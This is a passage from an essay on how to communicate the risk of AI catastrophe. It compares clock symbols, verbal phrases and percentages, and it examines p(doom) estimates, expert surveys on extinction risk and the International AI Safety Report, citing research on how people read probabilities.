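A clock setting cannot express either 10 per cent or 1.05 per cent, because its minutes don't stand for any agreed quantity. Verbal phrases at least specify the event, but people can interpret its probability and timing very differently. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One listener might take this to mean a 2 per cent chance within five years, and another a 40 per cent chance by next summer. Words such as "serious" also mix likelihood with severity, since a 1 per cent chance of extinction is serious and the same chance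 of rain is not.

A percentage is more exact than a clock, but only if people repeat all of it, including the period it covers. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly describes Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade, but the summary at the top uses "this decade". If this decade ends with 2030, that leaves a little over four years, and the same 10 per cent would imply a yearly risk of about 2.4 per cent.

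Of the four, scenarios best explain how harm could happen, but they make it seem more likely than it is. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood would also be a flood in North America. The earthquake gave the flood a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

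The same thing can happen with a story about AI. If a story has five steps, and each has a 60 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has less than an 8 per cent chance of happening, even though every step seems more likely than not. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by finding a flaw in one story and concluding that there is no danger, when a 10 per cent risk may be spread over dozens of different routes.

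The choice of story matters too. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who complained that most stories present AI as either a saviour or a menace and wanted more about its everyday uses. Interviews with scholars can't establish whether such stories would leave the public better informed.

### How readers interpret words and numbers

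The best evidence on verbal phrases for probability comes from research on climate reports. The UN's climate panel gives its phrases official meanings, so that "very likely" means a chance above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" a chance below 10 per cent. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, understood sentences from the panel's reports. Some participants could consult a table of the official meanings. Others read sentences with the numbers next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)".

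People who had only the table took "very likely" to mean less likely than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely, so their answers were much closer to 50 per cent. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought people's answers closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the phrases apart. This pattern was stable across countries. Earlier work by Budescu's team in the United States found that people's politics and their views on climate change also affected how they read the words. Someone who already fears AI will probably take "serious risk" to mean a higher figure than a sceptic will, and each will think the expert agrees with them.

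Campaigners may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments published in 2020. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, others also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website.

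People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range therefore seems safer than a vague caution. But the experiments used facts about the present, with fairly narrow ranges. An estimate of AI risk might range from 0 to 70 per cent, and some readers could reasonably take that to mean nobody knows. The experiments don't show how much such a wide range would reduce trust.

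Numbers can also mislead when a risk is small. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and filled in a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less. But when members of the public give a small percentage, they may mean little more than "not very likely".

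### What goes into a p(doom)

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Comparing these numbers can reveal a disagreement, since two researchers who both call the risk serious may find that one means 1 per cent and the other 50.

But "doom" has no fixed meaning, and many people give a probability without a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two high personal estimates with very different terms. The table compares them with the results of two expert surveys. The first, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), is the latest from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The second is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, the newest expert survey to ask for probabilities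 of catastrophe.

| Who | Event | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, as reported | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No limit | None | Median 10% |
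| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | Median 10% |

The researchers and the experts both gave a figure of 10 per cent, but they were estimating different risks. AI Impacts included a future in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose power, while the Forecasting Research Institute counted only mass death. The institute's experts also gave their 10 per cent only for a world of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For the same world, they put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030. A headline could use the survey to report a risk of 1, 2 or 10 per cent without misquoting anyone.

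Geoffrey Hinton's estimates show how much the time span matters. IMD's list gives his estimate as 10 per cent within 30 years, without strict regulation. In September 2026, he accepted 10 per cent within a decade as reasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If the risk is constant from year to year, the first estimate implies a yearly risk of about 0.35 per cent and the second about 1.05 per cent, three times as high. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, which should be reported alongside the number.

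Surveys of researchers are better evidence than one person's p(doom), but they have problems too. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers and heard from about 10 per cent of them, with few from the leading AI companies. The respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, this 56-year gap suggests that the wording had a large effect on the answers.

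The wording affects estimates of catastrophe less. When Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues ran the previous round in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey for framing the subject around extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. A researcher can worry most about disinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, so a well-informed person would want to know both results.

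Survey results also depend on who answers. Before the talk, the median answer in Kestin and Soares' self-selected Harvard audience was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI researchers had answered the same question in 2023 with a median of 5 per cent. Results also go out of date. In late 2024, 34 per cent of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts preferred slower AI development, and as many preferred faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so comparing the two surveys can't show how much opinion changed, but a warning that uses the 2024 figures should give their date.

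Someone who asks a chatbot instead will get a misleadingly tidy answer. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The equivalent range for human researchers in 2023 was 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Someone who asked five chatbots could get roughly the same number from each and mistake them for five independent opinions.

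### The report that few people will read

The International AI Safety Report takes the opposite approach to a clock by covering what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts wrote it with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its second edition came out in February 2026.

The report deals separately with misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and covers the evidence, the gaps in it and the available safeguards. On loss of control, for example, it explains that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause it but show early signs of some of them, and that experts disagree about how likely it is. A reader could use the report to answer most of the five questions, but it gives no single probability of catastrophe and recommends no particular laws.

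Hardly anyone outside government and research is likely to read such a long technical report, and a short summary may not solve the problem. In 2016 Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues analysed the language of the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers and found them much harder to read than newspaper coverage of the same findings. The summaries had not become noticeably easier to read over the years, despite the panel's efforts.

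This is a strong objection to replacing the clock with the report, but not to using the report as a source. A radio presenter with two minutes to fill could take one risk, one piece of evidence and one disagreement from it. A clock gives her an easier story, so she would need some of this work done for her. The report could, for instance, come with a few short passages that make sense when read aloud.

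### Pairing a clock with an estimate

A clock's makers could also keep the symbol and add what it leaves out. Beneath the picture, a newspaper might print something like this (with an invented bill):

> In late 2024, about half the AI researchers in one survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more. Others put it much lower, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it. One fear is that AI systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. Parliament will vote this spring on making companies report dangerous failures.

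The passage takes less than half a minute to read and touches on all five questions. Research on medicines gives some reason to think people would learn from it. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz and colleagues published a trial in which some people saw ordinary advertisements for two heartburn drugs, while others saw the advertisements with a small table of each drug's benefits and side effects. Sixty-eight per cent of those who saw the tables chose the more effective drug, compared with 31 per cent of the others. But the figures in those tables came from clinical trials, and putting a guess about AI in a table would not make it as reliable.

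The line about a response is the hardest to write honestly, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) can help. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk, counting an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars. Without new safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. With practical safeguards, they put it above 10 per cent for five. Nobody has yet put these safeguards in place, but a campaigner could truthfully say that the experts expect action to help. That would give people some reason to think action can work, which a clock reading alone does not.

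A more balanced message may also persuade fewer people to act. Battiston and colleagues showed some participants an invented politician's statement about AI and jobs. A balanced statement, which called the future uncertain and listed both benefits and harms, reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3.5 percentage points. A pessimistic one made no reliable difference to signing, although it increased demand for government action by 6.7 points. When the researchers questioned some participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. The statements were about the economy and contained no probabilities, so the results only hint at what a balanced warning about catastrophe would do.

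Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI clock combined with a passage giving an estimate, the reasons for it and a response. Researchers could randomly show people the clock, the passage, both or neither. A week later, they could ask everyone the five questions, how worried they are and whether they have contacted a politician. If the clock helps by getting people to read on, those who saw both should remember more than those who saw only the passage. If the clock misleads people, those who saw both should be more likely to say that scientists have measured the risk, even though the passage says otherwise.
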